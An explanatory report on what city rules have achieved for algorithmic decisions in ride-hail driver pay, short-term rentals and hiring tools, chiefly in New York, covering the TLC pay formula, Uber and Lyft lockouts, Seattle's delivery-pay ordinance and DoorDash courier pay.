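# What city regulation of algorithms has achieved: ride-hailing, short-term rentals and hiring tools

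## What is city algorithm regulation, and what powers does a city have?

City algorithm regulation consists of the local laws and agency rules that limit how companies use software to make decisions about people, such as what a driver earns for a trip, whether a visitor can book a flat for the weekend, and which applicants get a job interview. Cities took it up in the late 2010s, after ride-hailing and home-rental companies had grown quickly under laws that predated them. In *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, Fitsilis (2020) found only a handful of legal provisions aimed specifically at algorithms, including the European Union's data-protection regulation. Courts and agencies had settled most disputes under labour, competition, consumer or other general law.

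In the United States, states and municipalities are working out their own approaches in the absence of broad national legislation, according to *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog over city government. New York City has rules for ride-hail drivers' pay, short-term rentals and hiring software, and its experience is the fullest evidence so far on whether a city can usefully oversee AI.

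### Three ordinary cases

A passenger orders an Uber in Queens and rides 7.5 miles in 30 minutes. Uber's software picks the driver, sets the fare and calculates the driver's pay. The city sets a minimum for that pay but does not regulate the fare, according to the *Driver Pay* page of the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which licenses the city's drivers, vehicles and ride-hailing companies. Under the rates in force since August 2025, listed in the TLC's *Driver Pay Rates*, Uber owes the driver of an ordinary car at least $1.241 a mile and $0.659 a minute. For this trip, that is $9.31 plus $19.77, or about $29.

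Those rates include pay for the time a driver spends waiting or driving to a pickup. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) divides a base rate by the utilization rate, which is the share of drivers' logged-in time, or of their miles, that they spend carrying passengers. Its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example: if drivers have a passenger half the time, a company must pay $40 for a trip worth $20 at the base rates. Since 2025 the city has also regulated when the software can lock drivers out. A company must give 72 hours' notice before it shuts a driver out for a day, and once a driver logs in, it must generally keep the app open to them for 16 hours.

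Suppose someone lists a Brooklyn flat on Airbnb. Airbnb's software decides where the flat appears in the search results and handles the booking and the payment. New York's Local Law 18, adopted in 2022, concerns only the booking. According to the *Registration Law* page of the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement (OSE), short-term hosts must register with the office, and booking sites may not process transactions for unregistered rentals. Registration depends on much older housing rules, which OSE lists in *NYC Steps Up Enforcement of Illegal Short-Term Rental Activity*: nobody may let an entire apartment for fewer than 30 days, the host must live in the unit, and no more than two guests may stay. So the Brooklyn host can let a spare room for the weekend, with a registration, but not the whole flat.

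The last case is an accountant who applies for a job at a Manhattan office, where a program scores each application and recommends whom to interview. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, regulates whether the employer may use the program but leaves the score and the hiring decision to the employer. An independent auditor must have checked the program within the past year. The audit must include the impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces delivery workers' pay, enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for the public, states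 that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer whose audit finds a wide gap between groups can keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination.

Of the three measures, only the hiring law specifically regulates algorithms. The driver-pay rule is labour regulation and would bind Uber even if clerks calculated each payment by hand. Local Law 18 is a housing law that also imposes a duty on websites. Local Law 144, the hiring law, has a civil-rights purpose but applies only to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). DCWP defines an AEDT as a computer-based tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement.

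It is clear what counts as an Uber trip, but an employer has to decide whether its software counts as an AEDT before any duty arises. An outsider who sees no audit on the employer's website cannot easily tell whether the employer broke the law or concluded that the law did not apply. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) nonetheless keeps the same vocabulary, ordering a study of how "algorithmic tools" and AEDTs affect employees.

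### Where a city's power comes from

An American city has the powers that its state gives it. In New York, the main grant is Article IX of the state constitution, the "home rule" article. It allows local governments to pass laws on listed subjects, including the safety, health and well-being of the people within their borders. Those laws must be consistent with the constitution and with general state law, and the legislature can narrow the grant on matters that go beyond a city's own affairs.

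Rental rules show how state law limits a city's powers. *N.Y. Municipal Home Rule Law Section 11* bars local laws that change the Multiple Dwelling Law, the state statute on apartment buildings, though a city of a million or more may enforce a housing code that is at least as strict. The ban on letting whole apartments for under 30 days rests partly on the Multiple Dwelling Law. New York City could therefore set up a register to enforce it, but the Council could not have repealed the ban to benefit Airbnb hosts.

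The Charter and the Administrative Code pass some of this power on to agencies. Local Law 150 of 2018 directs the TLC to set a method for calculating drivers' minimum pay that accounts for their expenses. The TLC chooses the figures, but it must propose them publicly and take comments first. For the 2025 pay rule, it published a proposal on January 3, held a public hearing on February 5 and then, at the companies' request, took comments for another month. In response to an objection from Uber and Lyft that its cost estimate treated a car as worthless once the driver had paid off the loan, the TLC cut its expense figure for ordinary cars from $0.871 to $0.850 a mile. Courts can also review the rules. Judges upheld the original pay formula against a challenge by Lyft, but a suit by Uber over a later increase forced the TLC to explain its reasons and method more fully.

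A city's power also mostly stops at the city line, which complicates regulating software that operates across it. Local Law 144 covers jobs at an office in New York City, even if the employee is there only part of the week, as well as fully remote jobs attached to such an office and employment agencies located in the city. The TLC sets a separate rate for the miles beyond the boundary on trips that start in the city and end outside it. Seattle's minimum pay for delivery workers covers all of a delivery that begins in Seattle but only the Seattle portion of one that begins elsewhere.

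European cities are in a similar position, with national law playing the role that state law plays in the United States. The Council of Europe's *European Charter of Local Self-Government* (2013), the text of a 1985 treaty, leaves the basic powers of local authorities to each country's constitution or statutes, and lets those authorities act on any matter the law has not excluded or assigned to someone else. The resulting choice can be narrow. In France, national law has since 2025 allowed communes to lower the yearly limit on letting out a main home from 120 days to as few as 90, according to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Régulation des meublés touristiques*.

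European Union law also helps cities regulate short-term rentals. Where a local, regional or national authority runs a register, Regulation 2024/1028 requires booking platforms to randomly check the registration numbers that hosts enter, according to EUR-Lex's *Online short-term accommodation rental services data collection and sharing*. Where the authorities require it, platforms must also submit data on each property, monthly for most platforms and quarterly for those with fewer than 4,250 listings. The rules have applied since May 20, 2026, according to the EU Construction Platform's *Common EU rules on data sharing for short-term accommodation rentals* (2026). New York had to impose comparable duties through its own local law.

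A higher government can generally take back the powers it grants a city. Every measure described here is at risk of preemption, in which a state or national law cancels or forbids a city's rule.

### What a city can do with it

The strongest tool is the licence, because a company that needs one to operate, as Uber and Lyft do, has a lot to lose. Under the TLC's *Notice of Promulgation of Rules* (2021), a high-volume ride-hailing company needs a separate licence and must generally meet the requirements for other car-service bases too. Employers don't need a city licence to screen job applicants, so DCWP has no similar leverage over the firms covered by Local Law 144.

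Registration is a lighter form of licence. New York requires hosts to register and makes the booking sites, which are fewer and easier to find, check that they have. OSE's *Final Rules Governing Registration and Requirements for Short-Term Rentals* also require hosts to keep the details of each rental and hand them over on request.

Demands for data may matter most when a city regulates software, since an agency can seldom see a company's decisions any other way. Ride-hailing companies must send the TLC the position of every available vehicle at least every 60 seconds, and the reason whenever a driver becomes unavailable. One reason on the official list is "supply management", a lockout in which the company keeps a licensed driver off the app to limit the number available. Booking sites file quarterly reports with OSE, according to the office's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered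 to Host*.

Seattle collects weekly and quarterly totals from delivery companies. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), the office asked the large companies for one sample of raw records, used it to check their arithmetic and had them resubmit records where necessary. But it often cannot tell from totals alone what caused a change in the figures.

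Inspections work well for buildings and vehicles. The TLC, for instance, used its vehicle inspection records to estimate the value of drivers' older cars. Inspections are much less useful for a scoring model on a software vendor's server.

The city enforces these rules with fines and lawsuits. A ride-hailing company faces a $500 fine each time it fails to give notice of a lockout or logs a driver off too early. OSE prefers to get hosts and sites to comply before it penalises anyone. It filed its first suit under Local Law 18's new penalties only in 2025, over 10 apartments in the West Village, as it reports in *LL18 Report Sheds Light on Eliminated Illegal Rentals in NYC*.

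### How an agency finds violations

Under complaint-driven enforcement, an agency acts when someone reports a violation. DCWP's published procedure for Local Law 144 starts with a job applicant complaining through the city's 311 line or the department's website. The applicant should describe the job, give the name and type of the tool, include any notice from the employer and explain the suspected violation. This is hard to do for someone who may never learn that software scored the application, and an employer that skips the notice withholds the fact that would prompt a complaint. If the applicant suspects discrimination rather than a missing audit, DCWP passes the claim to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

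Under proactive enforcement, an agency looks for violations itself, through inspections or data. The TLC can search its trip records for underpayment without waiting for a driver to notice it. In an example from outside ride-hailing, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) announced a settlement in May 2026 with the delivery company Dlivrd over alleged breaches of the city's laws for app-based workers. The office linked the investigation to a compliance campaign for the football World Cup.

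New York's rental register goes further because the check comes before the booking, so a site that runs it properly never completes an illegal transaction. The agency then only has to make sure that a small number of sites are using the system. This kind of verification needs a yes-or-no fact that a computer can look up, such as whether a registration number is valid, so it can't establish whether a hiring tool is fair.

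### Four tests of achievement

Four questions help establish what a rule has achieved, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether firms complied, which can usually be checked from pay records or company websites. The second is whether firms changed their software or conduct, since a firm may post a notice and alter nothing else. The third is whether the people the rule was meant to help ended up better off, which requires a comparison with similar people the rule did not cover. The fourth is what side effects the rule had on customers, competitors or people outside the city.

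Companies can comply with a rule and change their conduct as intended, yet the rule can still fail the people it was meant to help. Seattle's delivery-pay ordinance, which took effect on January 13, 2024, seems to be an example. For each delivery, companies had to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that was more. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) compares couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, using records from Gridwise, an app that tracks gig work across platforms.

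The companies complied with the ordinance. The share of Seattle deliveries with base pay under $5 fell from more than half to almost none, and average base pay per delivery more than doubled. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats also added a flat fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Instacart and Uber Eats stopped letting customers tip at checkout.

For the most active couriers, total pay per delivery, including tips, rose by $3.56 from an average of $10.37, or about a third. But they completed about 26 percent fewer deliveries a month, so after the first month their monthly earnings were about the same as before the increase (1.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99). Their hours on the apps did not detectably fall, and they waited longer between jobs and drove further to reach them.

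An and colleagues attribute this mainly to free entry. Anyone could sign up to deliver, so higher pay per job drew in newcomers, who within three months were doing most of the Seattle deliveries in the data, while total deliveries fell. Tips also fell, and if they had held steady, couriers' monthly earnings would have risen. The researchers cannot say whether the apps removed the tip option at checkout because it was good business or to stir up opposition to the law.

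The city's own figures look better. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards calculated that couriers earned an average of $15.98 per hour online between January 2024 and June 2025, after expenses and before tips. An outside estimate for the period before the ordinance was as low as $3.17. The office had data on every courier at the five largest companies, whereas Gridwise covers only those who choose to use it and probably over-represents the most active. But all of the city's data date from after the ordinance took effect, so the office could not make a before-and-after comparison and did not try to show cause and effect. The $15.98 also excludes tips, which made up as much as 48.8 percent of earnings before the ordinance and about 14 percent afterwards, so part of the gain in company pay probably replaced tips. The comparison with the rest of the state is better evidence of whether established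 couriers took home more, at least for the first half year. It doesn't show whether occasional couriers gained a little, because the estimate for them was positive but too imprecise to rely on.

Customers bore some of the side effects. They paid new flat fees, and the companies' share of what customers paid rose from 18.5 percent in the first half of 2024 to 19.6 percent a year later, according to the city's data.

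## Did New York's pay formula for Uber and Lyft drivers work?

In Seattle, new couriers offset most of what the pay rule gave the busiest couriers. New York had faced the same danger six years earlier, when its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) asked the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich to assess a minimum it was drafting for ride-hail drivers. In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers*, Parrott and Reich (2018) calculated that 85 percent of the roughly 80,000 people then driving for the app companies earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses. A self-employed driver needs that much to match the city's $15 minimum wage, because the extra $2.22 covers the payroll taxes that an employer would pay and a little paid time off.

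Parrott and Reich traced the low pay to the companies' need for idle drivers. Uber and Lyft compete on how soon a car arrives, so they want plenty of empty cars nearby, and the drivers bear the cost of the cars and the waiting. Raising pay per trip would not fix this on its own, because drivers would work longer hours, everyone would wait longer between passengers, and hourly pay would fall again. Drivers also could not easily leave, since two-thirds had no other job and 80 percent had acquired their car to do this work. The economists therefore backed a formula that makes idle time expensive for the companies.

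### How the formula pays for waiting

The rule took effect on February 1, 2019. It covers companies that dispatch more than 10,000 trips a day. These were Uber, Lyft, Juno and Via at first, and are now only Uber and Lyft. For each trip, the rule sets a rate per minute, which pays for the driver's labour, and a rate per mile, which pays for the car. The TLC divides both by the utilization rate.

The per-minute rate, which pays for drivers' labour, is based on a wage of $17.22 an hour, or 28.7 cents a minute. In 2019 the TLC assumed that drivers had a passenger for 58 percent of the time they were logged in, so it divided 28.7 cents by 0.58 to get about 49.5 cents for each minute with a passenger. At that rate, an average driver earns the full $17.22 from the 34.8 minutes of each logged-in hour spent carrying passengers. The per-mile rate works the same way, so that the paid miles also cover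 the fuel and wear of driving to a pickup.

A lower utilization rate makes every trip more expensive for the company. A trip worth $20 at the base rates costs $34.48 at 58 percent utilization and, in the TLC's own example, $40 at 50 percent. Companies could therefore hold costs down by keeping drivers busy, and the simplest way to do that was to stop signing up new ones. But the formula sets minimum pay for each trip and does not guarantee an hourly wage, so a driver who waits longer than average earns less than $17.22 an hour even when the company pays for every trip correctly.

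The pay formula depends on knowing what drivers do between trips, which only the companies record. The TLC based its 58 percent figure on limited samples from the companies. Since 2019 it has required monthly data on trips, drivers' app sessions and vehicle locations. City agencies had some reason to prefer records to street inspections, since Uber once used software to avoid city inspectors.

### Results in the first year

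The companies complied with the pay rule. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) examined Taxi and Limousine Commission records of nearly 500 million trips from August 2017 to December 2019 in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*. Before the rule, about half of all trips paid less than the minimum it would set. In the rule's first month, 96 percent of trips paid at least the minimum, and over the rest of 2019 the share was 99 percent.

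Drivers' average pay before expenses rose 8.8 percent, from $28.27 an hour in June 2018 to $30.75 in June 2019, while consumer prices in the region rose about 1.5 percent. Weekly pay rose by $75, to $994. Someone who drove every week of the year would have gained about $3,900, well short of what the city had promised. Before the vote, the TLC estimated that 96 percent of drivers would gain nearly $10,000 a year (Fortune 2019), and Parrott and Reich had forecast $6,345 for the 85 percent of drivers below the standard. Koustas and colleagues estimated that drivers gained $340 million in total in 2019.

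Parrott and Reich, who made the original case for the rule, had expected it to raise average gross pay by 14 percent, to $25.76 an hour. Koustas and colleagues estimated that drivers already averaged $28.27 before the standard existed. They counted an hour only once when a driver had several apps open, which may explain part of the difference. If their figure is right, far fewer than 85 percent of drivers were below the standard by the middle of 2018.

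Passengers paid 5.9 percent more in June 2019 than a year earlier, before tolls and fees, but fares in Chicago, which had no pay standard, rose nearly as much. The average wait fell from 5.8 minutes to 4.8, although Parrott and Reich had predicted it would rise by 12 to 15 seconds. In the last three quarters of 2019, New Yorkers took 5.9 percent more trips than in the same months of 2018, compared with increases of 3.6 percent in Chicago and 8.3 percent in Seattle.

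It is harder to say how much of this the formula caused. The city had capped the number of for-hire vehicles in August 2018, and New York State began charging $2.75 for each app trip in central Manhattan the day after the pay rule took effect. Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers in April 2019. Koustas and colleagues therefore describe their results as the "bundled effect" of the policies. Two of the three researchers had advised the TLC on the rule and so had a stake in the outcome, though the pay figures come from the companies' records.

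Parrott and Reich expected more shared rides, which keep drivers busy for longer and would have earned a bonus of $1 per pickup under the draft standard. Instead, shared rides have fallen by about 95 percent since February 2019, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission. The pay rule probably didn't start the decline, because shared rides' share of trips fell in much the same way in Chicago during 2019. The Chicago comparison ends before the pandemic, so it doesn't show what caused the later decline.

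### Why it paid to lock drivers out

Each January the TLC calculated the industry-wide utilization rate for the previous calendar year. If the rate was at least 53 percent, the formula kept using 58 percent; otherwise it used the actual rate from March until the following March. So the $20 trip cost a company $34.48 after a year at 53 percent and $37.81 after a year at 52.9 percent, a difference of almost 10 percent on every trip paid at the minimum.

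A small cut in drivers' logged idle time was enough to bring the rate back over the threshold. Suppose drivers log 100 hours and carry passengers for 52.5 of them, a rate of 52.5 percent. If the companies log drivers off for one of the idle hours, the rate becomes 52.5 out of 99, or 53.03 percent, and next year's increase disappears, even though passengers get the same rides and drivers are no more productive.

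The TLC had meant the gap between 53 and 58 percent to prevent lockouts. David Do, then the TLC's commissioner, told the City Council in March 2025 that the gap gave companies room for small fluctuations, according to citymeetings.nyc's transcript of the testimony, *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). That worked while the true rate stayed above 53 percent, but it started to slip below that level in 2024. The TLC's records for May 2023 to April 2024 show a rate of 53.3 percent, which left the companies almost no margin.

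The gap also left drivers underpaid when nobody was locked out. With a true rate of 53.3 percent, a formula that divides by 58 percent pays about 8 percent less than needed to cover drivers' full working time. In the presentation *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules*, Glynn (2025), the TLC's policy research director, conceded that the mismatch lowered minimum pay without preventing lockouts.

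Because the TLC measured the rate across the industry, what each company had to pay drivers also depended on its rival's rate. A company that kept its drivers busy gained nothing if its rival's idle drivers pulled the average down. Lyft had feared the TLC's original plan to calculate a separate rate for each company, which would have made trips more expensive for smaller firms with emptier cars. When it sued in January 2019, Lyft said it did not object to the Council's law but that the TLC's formula would favour Uber. The TLC only ever used the industry average, and Lyft lost in court and again on appeal in 2020. Juno, which had also sued, left New York in November 2019, but no evidence in the record links its exit to the pay rule.

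### The lockouts

Uber and Lyft used the loophole at least twice. In 2019, some months after they froze recruitment, they limited how many drivers could log in at quiet times. They later resumed signing up drivers, and in May 2024 Uber began locking drivers out again. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024) reported that Lyft was threatening to do the same, which it later did, and that some drivers said they had lost as much as 50 percent of their earnings.

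A locked-out driver could open the app and see the map but could not accept a passenger. Drivers told City Limits that the lockouts lasted from five minutes to more than five hours. Uber showed one driver a red label that read "TLC rules force us to limit access."

The city first tried to negotiate, and on July 31, 2024, it announced a deal under which the companies would sharply reduce lockouts and stop adding drivers, and Lyft would reach a utilization rate of 50 percent over the year. When a council member asked what the penalties would be for breaking the deal, Do pointed to rules that the TLC had yet to write (citymeetings.nyc, *Details of the agreement between NYC, Uber, and Lyft*, 2024). He defended the deal as the quickest relief available, since making a rule takes months. The deal did not hold for long. Khafagy (2024), in *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal*,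 described a 62-year-old driver in Queens who was locked out again on the Tuesday after Labor Day.

*Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, from the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes how Bloomberg reporters measured the lockouts using drivers' screenshots. They collected more than 7,300 screenshots from nearly 900 drivers in about three weeks, through a WhatsApp tip line and fliers handed out in a drivers' car park near JFK airport. They checked the date, time and company on each image and discarded those they could not confirm. They found lockouts in practically every hour of every day, and 109 occasions when Uber had shut out drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access.

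The team also sampled fares at 83 addresses every ten minutes and found more than 430 lockouts close to places with surge pricing, where demand exceeded the supply of drivers. In nearly half of those cases the surge then increased. This undercuts Uber's claim that it restricted access only when demand was low. But these lockouts were only about 6 percent of the screenshots, so most were consistent with Uber's claim, at least as far as 83 addresses can show. The drivers were volunteers and made up about 1 percent of the city's total, so the data show that lockouts were common but not how many hours a typical driver lost.

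Neither company denied the practice when Bloomberg reported it. Uber agreed that lockouts were "horrible" and said the rule forced it to choose between restricting access at slow times and removing drivers altogether.

Bloomberg modeled six months of trips and estimated that each company had withheld millions of dollars. In the NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024), Brad Lander, then the city's chief financial officer and earlier the sponsor of the 2018 pay law, warned that inflated utilization could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year. A rough check suggests that this is high. Drivers were completing about 21 million trips a month. If the average trip paid around $20, which is the 2019 average raised in line with the minimum, lowering the utilization rate from 58 percent to just under 53 would add a little less than $500 million a year to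 drivers' pay. The true rate would have had to be about 48 percent for the loss to reach $1 billion.

Uber stopped locking drivers out in early September 2024, and Lyft stopped some time later. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the two companies had coordinated to limit drivers' pay.

### The 2025 rewrite

In June 2025 the TLC removed the step. The formula now uses fixed rates, 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance. The TLC calculated them from May 2023 to April 2024, the latest twelve months without lockouts, after Lander and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, demanded that it throw out the data from the lockout period. The rates no longer adjust automatically, so a company that locks drivers out in October no longer lowers its pay bill for the following March. The TLC has promised to publish utilization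 figures and to change the rates only through public rulemaking.

The formula has a separate rate for distance because drivers often wait between trips without moving, so they have a passenger for a larger share of their miles than of their minutes. The old formula applied the time-based rate to both, so it paid for more empty miles than drivers drove. Seattle and Minnesota had already studied or adopted formulas with separate rates.

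The TLC also re-estimated what a car costs to run and raised the base rate for an ordinary vehicle to $0.850 a mile. Dividing that by 0.685 gives a payment of $1.241 a mile, down from the published rate of $1.414 before the change, even though the estimate of expenses had gone up. The base rate per minute stayed at about 35.1 cents in August, but the payment per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659 because the base rate was divided by 53.3 percent instead of 58 percent.

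The table applies rates published by the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, including those in *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026), to two trips within the city.

| In force from | Per mile | Per minute | 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | 12 miles in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.414 | $0.605 | $28.76 | $32.09 |
| August 2025 | $1.241 | $0.659 | $29.08 | $31.37 |
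| March 2026 | $1.283 | $0.681 | $30.05 | $32.42 |

The shorter trip is the TLC's example. The TLC gives its pay as about $29.07, and the extra cent comes from rounding. The TLC called the change a 5.0 percent increase because it compared that figure with the $27.69 the trip paid at 2024 rates. But drivers had already received a 3.92 percent inflation raise in March 2025, so the August rule raised pay for the sample trip by about 1 percent from July.

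The change raised pay per minute and cut pay per mile, so drivers earn more on trips below about 19 miles an hour and less on faster ones. In the public comments included in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), one driver complained that the agency had cut "the most important part of our earnings", and another, who works the night shift, when traffic tends to move faster, reported lower earnings. The distance-based rate is probably the more accurate measure, but the change moved money from drivers who make long, quick runs to those stuck in Midtown traffic.

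The access rules deal with companies that might lock drivers out for other reasons. The 72-hour notice period copies the city's scheduling law for shop workers. The TLC chose 16 hours of guaranteed access because most drivers work fewer than 12 hours a day but often split them between the morning and evening rush. The 16 hours start again once a driver has been off the app for eight hours. The rule is also meant to prevent lockouts at one company from sending so many drivers to the other that it locks them out too. A company can still remove a driver without notice for lacking a licence, breaking TLC rules or breaking the company's own policies, including by refusing too many trips. With 72 hours' notice, it can also keep a driver off the app for ordinary business reasons.

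### What the companies objected to

The TLC first proposed a larger increase. In January 2025, its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2025) set the sample trip at $29.38, a rise of 6.1 percent. Glynn's presentation at the February hearing corrected a calculation error in the cost estimate, which brought the rise down to 5.85 percent. The rest of the reduction, to 5.0 percent, was the TLC's concession to the companies on the resale value of older cars.

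Uber had more complaints, which appear in the public comments in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025). The TLC had sent its expense survey to almost 90,000 drivers and received usable answers from about 5 percent. People who drove more than 40 hours a week made up twice as large a share of respondents as of all drivers. Uber also objected that the TLC had released some of the survey materials only hours before comments were due, and that it had chosen the period for measuring utilization after the fact.

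The strongest economic objection was that the TLC had caused some of the costs it was asking Uber to cover. The vehicle cap led drivers who could not get a licence for their own car to rent one, and the city's electric-car targets pushed them toward more expensive vehicles. Uber predicted that riders would end up paying.

The TLC replied that public data on expenses such as insurance and maintenance do not fit New York's ride-hail industry, so it had to survey drivers. It also compared its results with a study that Uber had paid for. The two were close on fuel (13.8 cents a mile against the Uber study's 13.6) and insurance (14.1 against 13.6). For buying the car, the largest expense for owners, the TLC estimated 28.0 cents and the Uber study 13.8. The resale adjustment took 3 to 4.5 cents off the estimates for cars that drivers own, so most of that gap remained in the final rate. Uber's doubts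 about the survey matter most for this expense, although the TLC checked drivers' answers against standard loan terms.

Lyft argued that higher pay would raise fares, reduce the number of passengers and eventually leave fewer drivers on its app. The TLC replied that it had heard such warnings since 2018 and had not seen enough evidence that they came true. The first-year figures support the TLC's view for 2019. For 2025, only the TLC's own summary statistics are available so far.

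Both companies had mixed feelings about the final rule. According to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025), Uber said that the old formula had created "perverse incentives", and Lyft called the change a step in the right direction but expected it to raise prices. Their objections didn't stop the rule, though an earlier Uber lawsuit had delayed until March 2023 a pay increase that the TLC adopted in November 2022.

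The TLC soon had to fix its own error in the rate for miles driven outside the city. For those miles, it uses a flat utilization rate of 50 percent, which doubles the base rate. The June rule set the payment at $1.758 a mile, twice the uncorrected estimate from January. In July, the TLC proposed $1.700, twice $0.850, in a second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2025). It adopted the lower rate effective September 22, 2025, and waived the usual 30-day wait, according to its *Statement of Substantial Need for Earlier Implementation* (2025). Inflation brought the payment back up to $1.757 in March 2026.

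### Since August 2025

The lockouts appear to have ended, since the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) refers to them in the past tense. It gives no count of fines, so it's unclear whether the city has ever imposed the $500 penalty. Shutting out 1,000 drivers on one day without notice could cost a company $500,000. But Uber had stopped locking drivers out nearly a year before the rule existed, amid press coverage and the threat of regulation, and the fixed rates have since removed the main reason to start again.

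Drivers' median weekly gross earnings ranged from roughly $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026. The TLC calls this consistent with levels since 2021, with a "modest uptick" from the new rates. In June 2019 the median was $976. The minimum pay for the sample trip rose by 26.3 percent between 2019 and August 2025. If the median had risen by the same percentage, it would be about $1,230, near the middle of the recent range. If the two series count drivers in the same way, weekly pay has roughly kept up with the minimum since June 2019. Most increases in the minimum have been adjustments for inflation, and the large gain in pay came in the first year.

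Passengers took 22.1 million trips on the apps in December 2025, 4.9 percent more than a year earlier. The average wait rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 in January 2026, which is within its range since 2018. Trips in Manhattan fell by 6.1 percent, but the TLC suspects this is mainly because Uber now passes many requests there to yellow taxis, more than 800,000 in one month.

The vehicle cap has helped to protect these gains, though no study isolates its effect. Seattle had no comparable limit on couriers. New York had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in good standing in February 2026, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019, and new licences go almost entirely to wheelchair-accessible cars. But the cap does not limit drivers, and for years the companies kept adding them, which produced the oversupply behind the 2024 lockouts. Some of the benefit of scarce licences also probably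 goes to the businesses that hold them and rent out the cars. About 30 percent of the ordinary cars in the TLC's cost model are rentals, and a rented petrol car costs $1.028 a mile to run, against $0.753 for one the driver owns.

The fixed rates also removed a penalty for signing up too many drivers. Under the original design, a company that did so would face a higher minimum the following year. Now it pays nothing extra for idle drivers until the TLC rewrites the rule. At the August 2025 rate, a driver who has passengers for 53.3 percent of an hour online earns $21.07 for labour. If utilization dropped to 48 percent, the driver would earn $18.98 for the same hour, and every trip would still comply with the law. The TLC could see the drop in its data, but correcting it would take a proposal, a hearing and quite possibly a lawsuit. The last full rewrite took about six months from proposal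 to vote.

Companies that want fewer drivers can also remove them permanently. The Council's Local Law 52 of 2026 generally bars large ride-hailing companies from quickly dismissing a driver without "just cause" or a genuine economic reason. Uber and Lyft sued in federal court in June 2026, according to CP24's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). They argue that the law violates their rights to due process and free speech and would force them to keep dangerous drivers.

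## How did New York recover $131.5 million from DoorDash?

New York's food couriers and ride-hail drivers work for some of the same companies, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), not the TLC, sets the couriers' minimum pay rate and investigates apps that pay less. The DCWP's settlement with DoorDash in September 2026 was the largest worker settlement in the city's history. Most of the money was for working time that DoorDash's software had left out when calculating pay.

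### The minimum pay rate

The ordinary minimum wage does not cover couriers, because the apps treat them as independent contractors. A 2021 city law led DCWP to set a separate minimum pay rate for them. It began at $17.96 an hour, according to Restaurant Dive, and rises every April. Since April 2026 it has been $22.13 before tips, as The Nation reported.

Each courier is entitled to that rate for time spent on deliveries, and DCWP's *Delivery Services Industry* adds that apps must follow "additional rules that increase pay". The most important covers on-call time, when a courier is logged in and waiting for an order. A company's total pay to all its couriers must cover both their trip time and their on-call time at the hourly rate, though the company has some freedom in how it divides the on-call pay among them. An hour of waiting therefore adds as much to the minimum the company must pay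 as an hour of delivering.

When the rule began, companies could pay couriers either about 30 cents for every minute logged in or about 50 cents for every minute of trip time. The two methods cost the same if couriers spend 60 percent of their time on trips. The trip-only method covers waiting time through a higher rate for trips, as the city's formula for Uber and Lyft drivers does.

In July 2023, DoorDash and Grubhub asked a state court in Manhattan for a temporary restraining order to stop the city's pay rule before it took effect (petition reproduced in Trellis, 2023). The court refused that autumn to block the rule, which took effect in December, about five months late. The companies kept litigating until June 2025, when DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats agreed to drop their lawsuits permanently. The deal also covered their challenge to the city's cap on what they charge restaurants, according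 to Insurance Journal's *DoorDash, Grubhub, Uber Eats Settle Wage Lawsuits Against New York City* (2025). The city kept its pay rule, and the companies got a promise of looser limits on restaurant fees, subject to a Council vote.

### How the companies adjusted

DoorDash raised customers' fees, and both DoorDash and Uber began asking for tips after customers had placed their orders instead of before, according to Insurance Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025). Apps also limited when couriers could log in, much as Uber and Lyft locked out drivers. Having to pay couriers for waiting time gave the apps a direct reason to limit logins, since fewer idle hours meant less pay owed.

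In January 2026 DCWP estimated that the design of the two apps had cost couriers more than $550 million in tips since 2023 (Khafagy, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani Announces Multimillion-Dollar Delivery Worker Wage Theft Settlement*). The pay rule covered what companies paid but not the design of the checkout screen, so the companies could offset part of the raise by changing how customers tipped.

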